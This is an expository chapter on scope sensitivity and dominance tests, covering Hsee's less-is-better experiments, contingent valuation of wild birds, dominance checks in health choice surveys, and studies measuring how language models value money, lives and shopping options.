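A dominance test shows whether a chooser ranks the better option higher, but not by how much. Suppose one donor would give $20 to a clinic that treats 200 patients and $20.50 to a clinic that treats 300, while another would give $20 and $30. Both satisfy monotonicity, but the second donor's gifts rise in proportion to the number of patients, while the first donor's barely rise. The two donors differ in scope sensitivity, the degree to which a valuation rises with the amount of the thing valued.

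A power function covers the whole range of cases:

V(x) = β · x^ρ

Here x is the amount, β is the value of one unit and ρ is the exponent. Doubling the amount multiplies the value by 2^ρ. With an exponent of 1, value is proportional to amount, as it is for the second donor. With an exponent of 0, all amounts above zero have the same value. The first donor's exponent is about 0.06. Monotonicity rules out only negative exponents, and a low positive one may be sensible, since people often want the first units of a good more than later ones.

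Low exponents still make monotonicity harder to test, because choices are noisy. Suppose the smaller clinic is worth 2 on the scale of the logit rule. With an exponent of 0.95, the larger clinic is worth 2.94 and is chosen 72% of the time. With an exponent of 0.1, it is worth 2.08 and is chosen 52% of the time. In about a third of ten-trial runs, a chooser with the lower exponent would pick the smaller clinic more than half the time, which a tester could easily mistake for a preference for less.

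People's sensitivity to amount depends heavily on whether they judge options alone or together. In separate evaluation, each respondent judges only one option, and the tester compares the answers of different groups. In joint evaluation, each respondent sees the options side by side.

### When less is worth more

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 104 students to imagine shopping for dinnerware in a clearance sale, at a shop where sets normally cost $30 to $60. One set had 24 pieces, all intact: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces than the smaller set. Some students saw only one set and others saw both, and all stated the most they would pay for each set they saw.

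A second experiment, with 69 students, used ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, leaving it visibly underfilled. Another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so that the ice cream rose above the rim. These are the average prices:

| Option | Judged alone | Judged side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces out of 40 | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces out of 24 | $32.69 | $29.70 |
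| Ice cream, 8 oz in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| Ice cream, 7 oz in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |

In both cases, students who saw only one option offered more for the smaller one, while students who saw the two together offered more for the larger. The samples were small, with 69 students spread over three versions of the ice cream questionnaire, but the reversal appeared again in another experiment with 98 students. That experiment showed the servings in life-size drawings instead of listing ounces, and the larger serving exactly filled its cup. Students who saw one drawing offered $1.80 for the larger serving and $2.23 for the smaller, overfilled one. Those who saw both offered $2.02 for the larger and $1.81 for the smaller.

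Hsee's explanation is the evaluability hypothesis. An attribute is hard to evaluate if the judge doesn't know its normal range or average. A person who judges an option alone gives more weight to the attributes that are easy to evaluate, even when the others matter more. In an earlier experiment by Hsee, students proposed salaries for candidates for a programming job that used an obscure computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 2.5 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered more. The students all knew what a good grade was, but few could have said whether 70 KY programs was a lot.

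Similarly, most people don't know whether 8 ounces of ice cream is a generous serving, so they judge it by how full the cup is, which is easy to see. With crockery, it is hard to judge whether 31 usable pieces is a lot without another set to compare, but nine broken pieces are obvious at once. Based on the hypothesis, Hsee expected that people in the ice cream trade, who know what 8 ounces is worth, would be less likely to make the mistake, and that it would probably disappear if both servings were overfilled.

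People can also judge a cheaper gift to be more generous when they consider each gift alone. In a study of 83 students, Hsee told some that a friend had given them a $55 wool coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. He told others that the gift was a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50. On a scale from 0 to 6, students rated the giver of the scarf 5.63 for generosity and the giver of the coat 5.00. This is weaker evidence than the dinnerware result, because the scarf isn't part of the coat and a student might reasonably think that buying near the top of a range takes more thought.

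The broken saucers probably don't explain why shoppers disliked the larger dinnerware set when they saw it alone. Broken saucers might suggest that someone had dropped the whole box, and the buyer would have to throw them away. But the students who saw both sets read about the same broken saucers and still offered more for the larger set. If the breakages had seriously worried people, these students should have been worried too.

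List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, found the same pattern with real money, which helps because people may be careless when they state hypothetical prices. In his field experiment in the market for sports cards, one bundle held ten good baseball cards and the other held the same ten plus three poorer ones. Bids were higher for the ten cards when bidders saw only one bundle, but higher for the thirteen when they saw both. A buyer could have thrown the three extra cards away, so it is hard to see how they could have lowered the bundle's value.

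### A bet that improves when it gets worse

Gambles show the effect in a purer form because every attribute is a number. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate the attractiveness of a bet from 0 to 20. One group saw a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise nothing, and rated it 9.4 on average. The other group saw the same bet, except that losing cost 5 cents, and rated it 14.9 on average, even though the small loss lowers the bet's average payout from $1.75 to $1.71.

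They again attribute this to the prize being hard to evaluate. Nine dollars is not obviously large or small, and a chance of 7 in 36 sounds poor, but $9 looks excellent beside a loss of 5 cents. Hsee cites a related result from Birnbaum and colleagues, who found that people could value a gamble between $96 and $0 more highly than the same gamble with $24 in place of the $0. Birnbaum's group attributed this to how people weight outcomes of different rank and size, so the two findings may not have the same cause. But in both, people who judged one gamble at a time valued it more when one of its outcomes was worse.

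Slovic and colleagues also let people choose between the bet and a certain $2. About a third took the bet when it had no loss, compared with about 60% when it included a 5-cent loss. Nobody saw the two bets together, so people were still evaluating them separately, even though they compared each bet with the $2. If a tester improved the bet by removing the loss and measured its win rate against the same $2, the win rate would fall by more than 25 percentage points.

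### What the comparison adds

The less-is-better effect usually disappears when people see the options side by side, because each option becomes the reference point for the other. A shopper who sees both dinnerware sets can tell that one has everything in the other and more, without knowing what 31 pieces are worth. The prices in the table above suggest that the comparison can work mainly by raising the value people put on the larger option or mainly by lowering the value they put on the smaller one. For the dinnerware, most of the change came from the larger set, whose price rose by almost $9 while the smaller set's fell by $3. For the ice cream, the price of the smaller serving fell by 70 cents, while that of the larger one rose by only 19 cents.

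A monotonicity test rests on four premises, and the one that fails here is that the chooser noticed the difference between the options. Hsee similarly argues that separate evaluations do not, strictly speaking, violate dominance. Only the experimenter knows that one option is better, and no student knowingly preferred fewer plates. The joint prices show that the students did want more usable crockery, so it would be a mistake to conclude otherwise from the separate prices.

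Hsee thinks people construct their preferences when asked, from whatever comparisons are available. On that view, neither the joint prices nor the separate ones in the table reveal a value that people already held, and the direction of the preference is much better established than any of the prices. The students who compared the dinnerware sets valued the extra seven pieces at $2.33, but a third set on the same page might well have changed that figure.

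There is even a case for trusting separate evaluation, since people usually consume things one at a time. Someone eating an overfilled cup of ice cream isn't picturing a larger cup. Hsee imagines a novelist who asks a critic which of two versions of a book is better. The critic compares them, but each future reader will see only one, so the critic could choose the version that readers would enjoy less. Joint evaluation is the better guide to which option contains more of what people want, but separate evaluation may better predict how they will feel about the one they get.

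Joint evaluation works when the options line up attribute by attribute, so that the reader can see what one has and the other lacks. Seeing the options together isn't always enough, since the people who chose the worse of two gambles with hidden dominance had both in front of them.

### How much is a bird worth?

The most heated argument about sensitivity to amount came from environmental economics. The survival of wild birds has no market price, so economists who need to value it, for instance after an oil spill, ask people what they would pay for it. This method is called contingent valuation, and the answers are stated preferences. A scope test checks those answers by asking different groups about different amounts of the same good.

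In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what their households would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl were drowning. Some read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The number of birds saved grew a hundredfold from the smallest version to the largest, but the average answer grew by only 10%, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.02.

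Daniel Kahneman and others concluded that such answers express the strength of a feeling rather than a price. On their account, the question brings to mind an image, perhaps of a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and respondents state in dollars how strongly they feel about it. The number of birds has almost no effect on the answer because it isn't part of the image. If this is right, the $80 measures an attitude, and it would make no sense to multiply it by the number of households to calculate damages.

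Richard Carson, an economist who had worked on the State of Alaska's survey of the damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill, replied that the bird survey was poor because shoppers filled in a questionnaire in a mall, a setting unsuited to getting careful answers about an unfamiliar programme. The questionnaire also described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so respondents who looked at the percentages would have seen three small and fairly similar benefits. Carson reviewed several dozen scope tests and found higher payments for larger amounts in most of them, particularly those based on long in-person interviews. Exxon had paid for the bird study, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

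He also argued that economic theory requires only that payments not fall as the number of birds rises. If people care a great deal about saving some birds and much less about saving more, a nearly flat curve accurately reflects what they want. This defence is hard to refute with a scope test alone, because both sides would predict a flat curve. The evaluability hypothesis adds a third possible explanation. Each shopper saw only one number, and few people know whether 20,000 is a large number of waterfowl, so even people who care about the number of birds could offer about the same amount whichever number they saw.

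The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman proposed a test that could separate diminishing value from the expression of an attitude. Divide a benefit into parts A and B. A person with consistent values should satisfy

WTP(A) + WTP(B, once A is in place and paid for) = WTP(A and B together)

where WTP is willingness to pay. The equation holds however quickly the value of extra units diminishes, because the second term already takes A as given. (The payment for A also leaves the person slightly poorer, but that hardly matters when the sums are small.)

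In the bird example, A could be saving the first 2,000 birds and B saving the next 18,000. If people really would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $78 to save 20,000, the extra 18,000 are worth about nothing to them. A new group of respondents, told that a programme they have already paid for is saving 2,000 birds, should therefore offer close to $0 to save 18,000 more. If respondents are instead expressing their feelings about oiled birds, they would offer about $80 again, and the two payments would total about twice what people offered to save all 20,000 at once.

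Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran a test of this kind in 2015 on a well-regarded survey about cleaning up a river and lake. The payments for the separate parts added up to about three times the payment for the whole. The economist John Whitehead later objected that the data were too noisy to support the conclusion. If the result is right, diminishing value can't fully explain that survey's results. But the result doesn't show that respondents were indifferent to the amount of clean water, since they might have ranked the amounts correctly if they had seen them together.

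### Language models rating sums of money

Language models show a similar gap between judging options alone and judging them together. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) told each model that it was about to pick one of two shapes at random. One shape would win (or lose) it a certain sum, and the other would bring no gain or loss. The model then rated how it would feel about winning or losing the sum, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg do not take the ratings as evidence that the models feel anything. They used 20 sums, from £0.20 to £12, each as both a gain and a loss, for a total of 40 outcomes, and ran each model 30 times in each condition.

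Nine chat models rated every sum in a prompt of its own. The researchers fitted the power function given at the start of this section to each model's ratings, with separate parameters for gains and losses, and the exponents ran from 0.01 to 0.37. For comparison, the standard estimate for people is about 0.88, though it comes from choices and not from ratings. The practical difference is easy to work out. The ratio between the ratings of £12 and £1 is 12^ρ:

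- with an exponent of 0.1, 12^0.1 ≈ 1.28, so £12 rates 28% higher than £1
- with an exponent of 0.95, 12^0.95 ≈ 10.6, so £12 rates more than ten times as high

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had the flattest curves, with exponents of 0.03 for gains and 0.01 for losses. The fitting procedure did not allow exponents below 0.01. At that exponent, losing £12 is only 2.5% worse than losing £1, so the model was about as insensitive to the amount of money lost as the Atlanta shoppers were to the number of birds.

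Two models, GPT-5 nano from OpenAI and Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also rated the sums under two other conditions. In the memory condition, the sums still came one at a time, but each prompt included the model's earlier questions and answers. In the joint condition, the model saw all 40 outcomes in one list and rated them in a single reply. The last two columns of this table follow from the fitted curves for gains:

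| Model and condition | Exponent | Rating of a £1 win | Rating of a £12 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, each sum alone | 0.16 | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano, earlier ratings in view | 0.34 | 21 | 48 |
| GPT-5 nano, all sums together | 0.98 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.5, each sum alone | 0.20 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier ratings in view | 0.56 | 11 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5, all sums together | 0.96 | 4.6 | 50 |

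With losses included, the exponents in the joint condition were between 0.87 and 0.98. The pattern repeated when percentage moves in a stock's price replaced the shapes. Exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for moves rated alone, 0.52 to 0.68 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.98 to 0.99 for the full list.

Marks and Vollberg conclude that the models construct their valuations when asked, much as Hsee concluded about people. There is a simpler explanation for GPT-5 nano, which in 25 of its 30 joint runs gave the sum, rounded to a whole number, as its rating (12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it). Marks and Vollberg count these as legitimate ratings, but copying the number produces an exponent close to 1 whatever the number stands for, so these runs are weak evidence of how the model values money.

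Kimi K2.5 provides better evidence, because its joint ratings rose to the top of the scale and so can't be copies. But the fitted rating for the largest win in the list is almost exactly 50, the highest available. Marks and Vollberg point out that people rating a set of items also tend to spread their answers over the available range. If the list had run up to £1,200, £12 would presumably have scored much lower. The joint ratings therefore show how the model ranks and spaces the sums within a list, but probably not what £12 is worth to it.

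The memory condition rules out the format of the reply as the cause of the change, because the model still gave one number at a time and the exponents still rose. Individual runs varied widely around the averages, with some curves nearly straight lines and others nearly steps. The limits of the scale alone cannot explain the flat curves, because the same limits applied in every condition. Marks and Vollberg did not test a wider or unlimited scale, which might have raised the exponents for sums rated alone.

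The models also generally rated gains more strongly than losses when they judged each sum alone, but this difference mostly disappeared when they judged sums together. In the separate condition, eight of the nine models gave a win of £1 a stronger rating than a loss of £1, which is the opposite of the usual finding about people's choices. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. In the joint condition, the difference disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed slightly for Kimi K2.5. Ratings of single sums alone would therefore suggest that these models care more about winning than losing, but that result depends on the question format.

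In all these conditions the fitted exponents were positive, so the curves satisfy monotonicity even where they are almost flat. A model with a flat rating curve could still be sensitive to amounts when it had to choose. The researchers also offered each model choices between gambles and guaranteed sums. GPT-5 nano, whose exponents for single ratings were 0.16 and 0.17, took the gamble 99.9% of the time when the gamble had the higher average payout and 0.2% of the time when it had the lower. A formula based on the amounts of money predicted these choices much better than one based on the model's own ratings. The experiments on people would suggest this result, since a choice always puts two options side by side.

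### Exchange rates between lives

Sensitivity to amount matters a great deal for the best-known use of stated preferences in language models. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated that ratio in three steps rather than asking the model for it.

The first step was to write outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a given country and N took a range of values. Forced choices between these outcomes gave each one a utility, by the fitting method described earlier. Next, they fitted a curve to the utilities of each good:

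U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

The slope a_X measures how much the model's utility responds to the number, and b_X is the utility of a single unit. Finally, they looked for the quantities at which two goods have the same utility. Setting U_X(N) equal to U_Y(M) and solving for M gives

M = exp[(a_X · ln N + b_X − b_Y) / a_Y]

So N units of X are worth M units of Y. If both goods have the same slope a, this reduces to a constant rate:

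M / N = exp[(b_X − b_Y) / a]

The numerator is the model's preference for one good over the other at equal quantities, and the denominator is the slope, which measures the model's sensitivity to amount. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from low sensitivity to amount. Suppose two countries differ by 1.15 on the utility scale. The exchange rate is about 3 to 1 if the slope is 1, about 10 to 1 if it is 0.5, and nearly 100,000 to 1 if it is 0.1, although the model's preference between the countries is the same in all three cases.

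A rate of 10 to 1 means that moving a life from one country to the other changes the utility as much as going from one life to ten in the same country. If the utility hardly changes between one life and ten, the preference between countries may be tiny. Determining whether GPT-4o has a strong national bias therefore requires the slopes as well as the ratio.

Fitting these curves also assumes monotonicity. A logarithmic curve with a positive slope rises everywhere, so it ranks 100 lives above 10 even if the fitted utilities rank them the other way round. Mazeika and colleagues checked the fit and dropped any good whose average squared error was above 0.05. That filter is sensible for the calculation, but it removes goods with badly disordered utilities from the results instead of counting them as failures of monotonicity. Smaller disorders can pass the filter, because the threshold allows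 a typical error of about 0.22, whereas with a slope of 0.1 doubling the number of lives adds only 0.07 to the utility.

Such reversals occur because the first step estimates a separate utility for every quantity, with nothing linking $600,000 to $800,000. The algorithm uses only some of the pairs, so it may not include a direct comparison of those two amounts and may infer the wrong order from their comparisons with other things. Testing every pair often puts all the sums in the right order. The reversals are therefore more likely to be estimation errors than preferences for less money, and fitting the curve smooths them out.

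Fitting a separate curve to each good causes a different difficulty, because goods with different slopes have no single exchange rate. If good X has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 0, and good Y has a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of 0.5, one unit of X is worth 0.29 units of Y, but 1,000 units of X are worth about 9,000 units of Y. The curves cross at about 12 units, so X looks less valuable than Y below that quantity and more valuable above it. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one reciprocal rate for each pair of goods. This is reasonable when the slopes are close, but can mislead when they aren't.

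The wording of the options matters too. The model has to choose which state of the world it would prefer, and news that doctors have saved someone from an illness also implies that the person was ill. That bad news may be more surprising in one country than in another, and if so, the utilities reflect more than the value of a life. The gaps between countries were much smaller in reruns where the prompt stated explicitly that only one of the two outcomes would happen.

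Exchange rates also move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before it answers. The formula allows two explanations. Reasoning might shrink the gap between the countries, perhaps because it brings up the principle that lives ought to count equally. Or it might make the model's answers depend more on the numbers, which would raise the slopes and move every rate towards 1 even if the gap stayed the same. Comparing the slopes with and without reasoning would show which had happened.

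## Dominated options in consumer and health surveys

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, rather than naming a price as they do in contingent valuation. Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each attribute matters. The method is common in health research, where it can show how much risk patients would accept for a better treatment.

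Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026), in *Guidance or Misdirection?*, describe a survey of 626 people with heart failure. The options were implantable devices with these attributes:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Benefit | None; an extra year with mild symptoms; an extra year with marked symptoms; both |
| Risk of death within 30 days | 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% |
| Risk of a complication needing two days in hospital | 0%, 5%, 15%, 40% |
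| Adjustable over the internet | No, yes |

A level is one of the values an attribute can take. Each patient answered eight questions, with different combinations of levels, and chose each time between Device A, Device B and No Device. The researchers then fitted the logit rule to the answers, with the value of an option equal to the sum of its parts:

V = β_1·x_1 + β_2·x_2 + … + β_K·x_K

Here x_k is the level of attribute k and β_k is a coefficient that measures how much the attribute counts.

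Most of the questions have no right answer, since a patient may reasonably accept more risk for an extra year or refuse it. To check that people understand the task, researchers often add a question in which one option dominates. The heart failure survey included this question in its training. Both devices carried risks and offered no benefit, so No Device dominated them on the attributes shown.

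### How many failures to expect

Even a patient who cares about every attribute will sometimes choose a dominated option. Suppose two devices are identical except that one has a 2% risk of death and the other 5%. Genie and colleagues estimated coefficients of −0.228 for the 2% risk and −0.605 for the 5% risk, both relative to no risk, from the answers of 340 of the patients. The gap is 0.377, so the probability of choosing the riskier device is

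1 / (1 + exp(0.377)) ≈ 41%

These patients disliked the risk of death, yet about two in five would fail this test. The expected failure rate falls as the difference between the devices grows:

| Advantage of the better device | Gap in value | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% risk of death instead of 5% | 0.377 | 41% |
| 2% risk of death instead of 15% | 1.123 | 25% |
| The same, and 5% risk of complications instead of 40% | 1.995 | 12% |
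| The same, and an extra year with mild symptoms | 2.715 | 6% |

Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, used this calculation to find out whether people fail dominance tests more often than they should. They reviewed 112 health studies published in 2015, of which 28 included a dominance test. The reason researchers most often gave for including one was concern about participants' understanding, and only three studies mentioned rationality. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 21%, and 46% of the 28 studies excluded participants based on the test.

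Half of the research teams supplied the details needed to calculate an expected rate, which gave 15 sets of options. These six show the range:

| Subject of the survey | Respondents | Observed failures | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses who prescribe medicines | 451 | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| Priorities in health care | 656 | 5.0% | 36.6% |
| Injections for type 2 diabetes | 245 | 4.3% | 25.8% |
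| Genetic testing before an epilepsy drug | 82 | 6.1% | 49.4% |
| Drugs for advanced breast cancer | 155 | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| Meningococcal vaccine | 449 | 0.7% | At most 0.1% |

Only the surveys about cancer drugs and the vaccine had significantly more failures than the fitted model predicted. Of the other 13, seven had fewer, five had about as many, and one had no observed rate to compare. Both excesses were small. About nine people failed the test in the cancer drug survey, compared with a predicted five, and three failed in the vaccine survey, compared with a predicted one or none. The survey about nurses, the only one with a failure rate above 10%, had no truly dominant option in its test.

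People probably fail less often than predicted because the logit rule assumes the same amount of noise in every question. Weighing an extra year of life against a risk of complications is hard, but seeing that one option is better on every line requires no weighing. A model fitted mostly to hard questions will therefore overstate how often people make errors on an easy one.

Tervonen and colleagues recognise a serious weakness in this comparison. A badly designed survey produces small coefficients, which imply small gaps in value and a high expected failure rate, so almost any result will look acceptable. In the epilepsy survey, even the most lopsided possible question had an expected failure rate of 49%. That high rate mainly shows that the survey measured very little, although it makes a failure rate of 6% look excellent. Tervonen and colleagues consider a survey well designed when the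 expected rate is low and the observed rate is even lower.

### Finding the careless respondents

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of careless respondents who fail it, and its specificity is the share of careful respondents who pass it. A single dominance question has low sensitivity, because anyone who picks at random between two options has a 50% chance of passing.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 respondents answer at random, while the other 900 answer carefully but fail the question 12% of the time, as in the third row of the table of devices. Then 50 careless respondents and 108 careful ones will fail. A researcher who excludes everyone who fails will lose about two careful people for every careless one, and will keep half of the careless ones. If careful people fail only 1% of the time, the researcher will wrongly exclude just nine of them, but will still keep half of the careless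 ones.

Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022), in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, tested such questions in four new surveys. They also tested the practice of asking the same question twice, and compared both with a statistic called the root likelihood, which marketing researchers use. It needs no special questions:

RLH = (P_1 · P_2 · … · P_T)^(1/T)

P_t is the probability that the fitted model gives to the option the respondent chose in question t, and T is the number of questions. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the score is 0.82. Someone who guesses between two options scores about 0.5 or less.

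In all but one scenario, the dominance and repeated questions did considerably worse than the root likelihood. Jonker and colleagues call these questions unreliable and object that each one takes the place of a question that could have revealed a trade-off. The comparison may slightly favor the root likelihood, because the benchmark for a good respondent was also a fitted choice model. The root likelihood can also miss a bored respondent who always chooses the cheapest option, since those choices are easy to predict and can produce a high score.

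Ordinary questions can provide other checks. Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, gave researchers a program that runs up to six tests on existing answers, and received results from 55 data sets. At least two of the tests could be run on 51 of them, though many of the surveys had not been designed to include any. Researchers rarely report the results of such tests.

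None of these methods shows why someone failed. In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) asked respondents for their reasons. Their survey had 12 ordinary questions and two validity tests, and 34 of the 201 respondents failed at least one test. Between 38% and 42% of those who failed gave a reason other than ignoring information or taking a shortcut. That is at most about 14 people, some of whom may have made up a reason afterwards to justify a mistake. Still, it is enough to support the conclusion that a failure is an "unexpected response" that calls for a follow-up question.

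### A device with risks and no benefit

In the heart failure survey, 340 of the 626 patients (54%) chose one of the two useless devices in the training question. A random half of these patients then saw a message saying that the device would not improve their ability to do daily activities and carried a risk of death or complications. Given the chance to answer again, 121 of the 170 (71%) still chose a device.

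These figures are less surprising than they look. Two of the three options were devices, so a patient who picked at random would choose a device 67% of the time, both before and after the message. But guessing can't fully explain the results, because in the eight main questions the same 340 patients favoured devices with larger benefits and lower risks, and their coefficients fell steadily as the risk of death rose. In those questions, patients who had not seen the message chose No Device only about 10% of the time, compared with the 33% that guessing would produce.

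Genie and colleagues think the labels were partly responsible. After adjusting for the listed attributes, the odds of choosing an option called "Device A" or "Device B" were 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds of choosing "No Device" across the full sample. Patients may prefer doing something to doing nothing, or may assume that a device has benefits the survey left out. In either case, the options differed in more than the listed attributes, so the second premise of a monotonicity test fails.

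*Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (Healthcare Economist blog, 2026) suggests that many of these patients already believed that such devices work. Being told that a device would not help with daily activities might not change their minds about its other effects. Consistent with this explanation, patients among the 340 who already had an implanted device were less likely to choose No Device in the main questions.

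The survey didn't ask patients for their reasons, though, so strong prior beliefs are only a possible explanation. In interviews the researchers held with six people before the survey, three chose a useless device. When asked about it, they said they had made a mistake and would switch. The No Device option also appeared in the same place in every question, so a position effect could have contributed.

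The message affected the main questions too. The average probability of choosing No Device rose from 9.6% to 18.0%. Choices also became noisier, though the researchers had expected them to become more consistent. The message multiplied every gap in value by about 0.76, so a gap of 1.995, which implied a 12% failure rate in the earlier table, would now imply 18%. Among the roughly one-fifth of these patients who were keen on devices but sensitive to risk, the multiplier was only 0.18, which would turn an 88% preference into a 59% one. Genie and colleagues suspect that some patients began to second-guess themselves, and they recommend better training before the survey rather than corrections during it.

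### Whether to exclude people who fail

Those who favour exclusion argue that careless answers add noise and pull every coefficient towards zero, so a few hundred people clicking at random can hide what the others want. Tervonen and colleagues reply that people who fail the test may have lower health literacy or weaker numeracy, so a sample without them no longer represents the patients who will use the treatment. They add that excluding these people may make the data tidier but the conclusions less applicable outside the survey, and that the logit rule already allows for some failures.

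Ten of the 28 studies in their review checked whether exclusion affected the results, and it made no difference in any of them. This suggests that exclusion neither harmed nor improved the results of those studies much. It would matter much more in the heart failure survey, where it would remove over half of the patients. The remaining patients would all have declined a device at least once, so the results would probably understate how willing patients are to accept one.

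The health economist F. Reed Johnson, who also worked on the 55 data sets, goes further in *Comment on: Taking the Shortcut* (2023), arguing that researchers have no good way to distinguish inattention from a clear preference that the survey fails to accommodate. Someone who always chooses the safest treatment might be ignoring everything else, or might never have seen a benefit large enough to justify the extra risk. Johnson also describes a survey in which people who had declined two vaccines then had to choose one, and all chose the cheaper one. Their choices pass any test of monotonicity in price, but researchers can't infer from them which vaccine these people would rather have, because they wanted neither.

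One failed question is too little evidence to justify discarding a person's other answers. The case for exclusion is much stronger when the other answers also look like guesses, judged by their root likelihood. When the other answers are orderly, as they were for the heart patients who failed, it is better to keep them and find out why the respondent chose the dominated option.

### Language models as shoppers

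Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave language models a similar test in a mock online shop. Each page showed eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. The instructions described no particular customer and told the model to use its judgement about what would suit a typical person. Choosing at random would produce a failure rate of 87.5%. These are the results for five models from 2024 and 2025, all of which newer ones have since overtaken:

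| Model | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | One rating higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers also fitted a logit model to choices among eight different products, which lets us calculate an expected failure rate. For GPT-4.1, the coefficient on the logarithm of price was −1.612, so a 1% discount raises a listing's value by only 0.016. With eight otherwise identical listings, the logit model predicts that GPT-4.1 will miss the cheapest one about 87% of the time, but it missed it 9.3% of the time.

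The health surveys showed the same pattern, but it is far more extreme here. As with the investment portfolios, the better option was easy to spot, so a low failure rate is weak evidence of how consistently a model weighs price against brand, reviews and other differences between real products.

The models explained their reasoning before choosing, so Allouah and colleagues could examine the explanations that preceded failures. Some treated all the listings as identical, especially with the 1% discount. In others, the model identified the best listing and then chose a different one without saying why. The rest gave a reason, such as preferring the "standard" price, dismissing the lower one as a display error, or considering the difference too small to matter. Only the explanations that treated the listings as identical clearly show a failure to notice the difference. However, a model's written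 explanation, like a respondent's recollection, may not reflect what produced the choice.

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and Goethals (2025) found that models sometimes turned down €1,000 when there was no wait, and sometimes accepted €1 for waiting ten hours.

### What a model would pay for a harbour view

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, ran a full choice experiment on language models. They took the attributes from a survey that Masiero, Heo and Pan had designed for a hotel in Hong Kong: view, floor, club access, free minibar contents, guest smartphone, cancellation policy and price, which ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The attributes combine into 480 possible rooms, which they paired at random into 240 questions. In each prompt, they told the model that it made all decisions for a user and had to answer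 A or B.

Willingness to pay for an attribute is the rise in price that exactly cancels its benefit. If the attribute adds β_k to a room's value and each extra dollar adds β_price, which is normally negative, then

β_k + β_price · WTP = 0, so WTP = −β_k / β_price

For GPT-4o, once the coefficients are back in their original units, access to the club adds 7.44 and each Hong Kong dollar subtracts 0.0055. Dividing one by the other gives about HK$1,349. The same calculation produced these values, in Hong Kong dollars:

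| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

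All the estimates have the expected sign, so on average each model preferred more of every amenity and a lower price. Their sizes are less plausible. For example, Llama's choices imply a willingness to pay more for the right to cancel than the cheapest room costs. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a scale for comparison, since a model's preferences need not match those of hotel guests.

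The table also leaves out the four models that did worst. All were smaller models, and the researchers dropped each one because the logit model explained little of its behaviour, it kept choosing the first option, or it appeared to prefer higher prices.

### Where the estimates break down

Order bias was most severe in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which always chose the first room. Llama 3.3 70B also favoured the first room. In its fitted model, being listed first added 1.98 to a room's value and each dollar of price subtracted about 0.0021, so being first was worth about HK$960, nearly twice as much as the harbour view. If two rooms are identical except that one costs HK$800 more, the fitted model predicts that Llama 3.3 70B will choose the more expensive room 58% of the time when that room is listed first and 3% of the time when it is listed second. For Gemini, being listed first was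 worth only about HK$100.

A model that follows a fixed rule causes a different problem. When the prompt described the user as a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. Its choices were perfectly monotone in price, but they contained no trade-offs, so they can't be used to estimate willingness to pay. Models may follow a similar rule for ratings when shopping. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of 17 models, and price had less effect when ratings differed.

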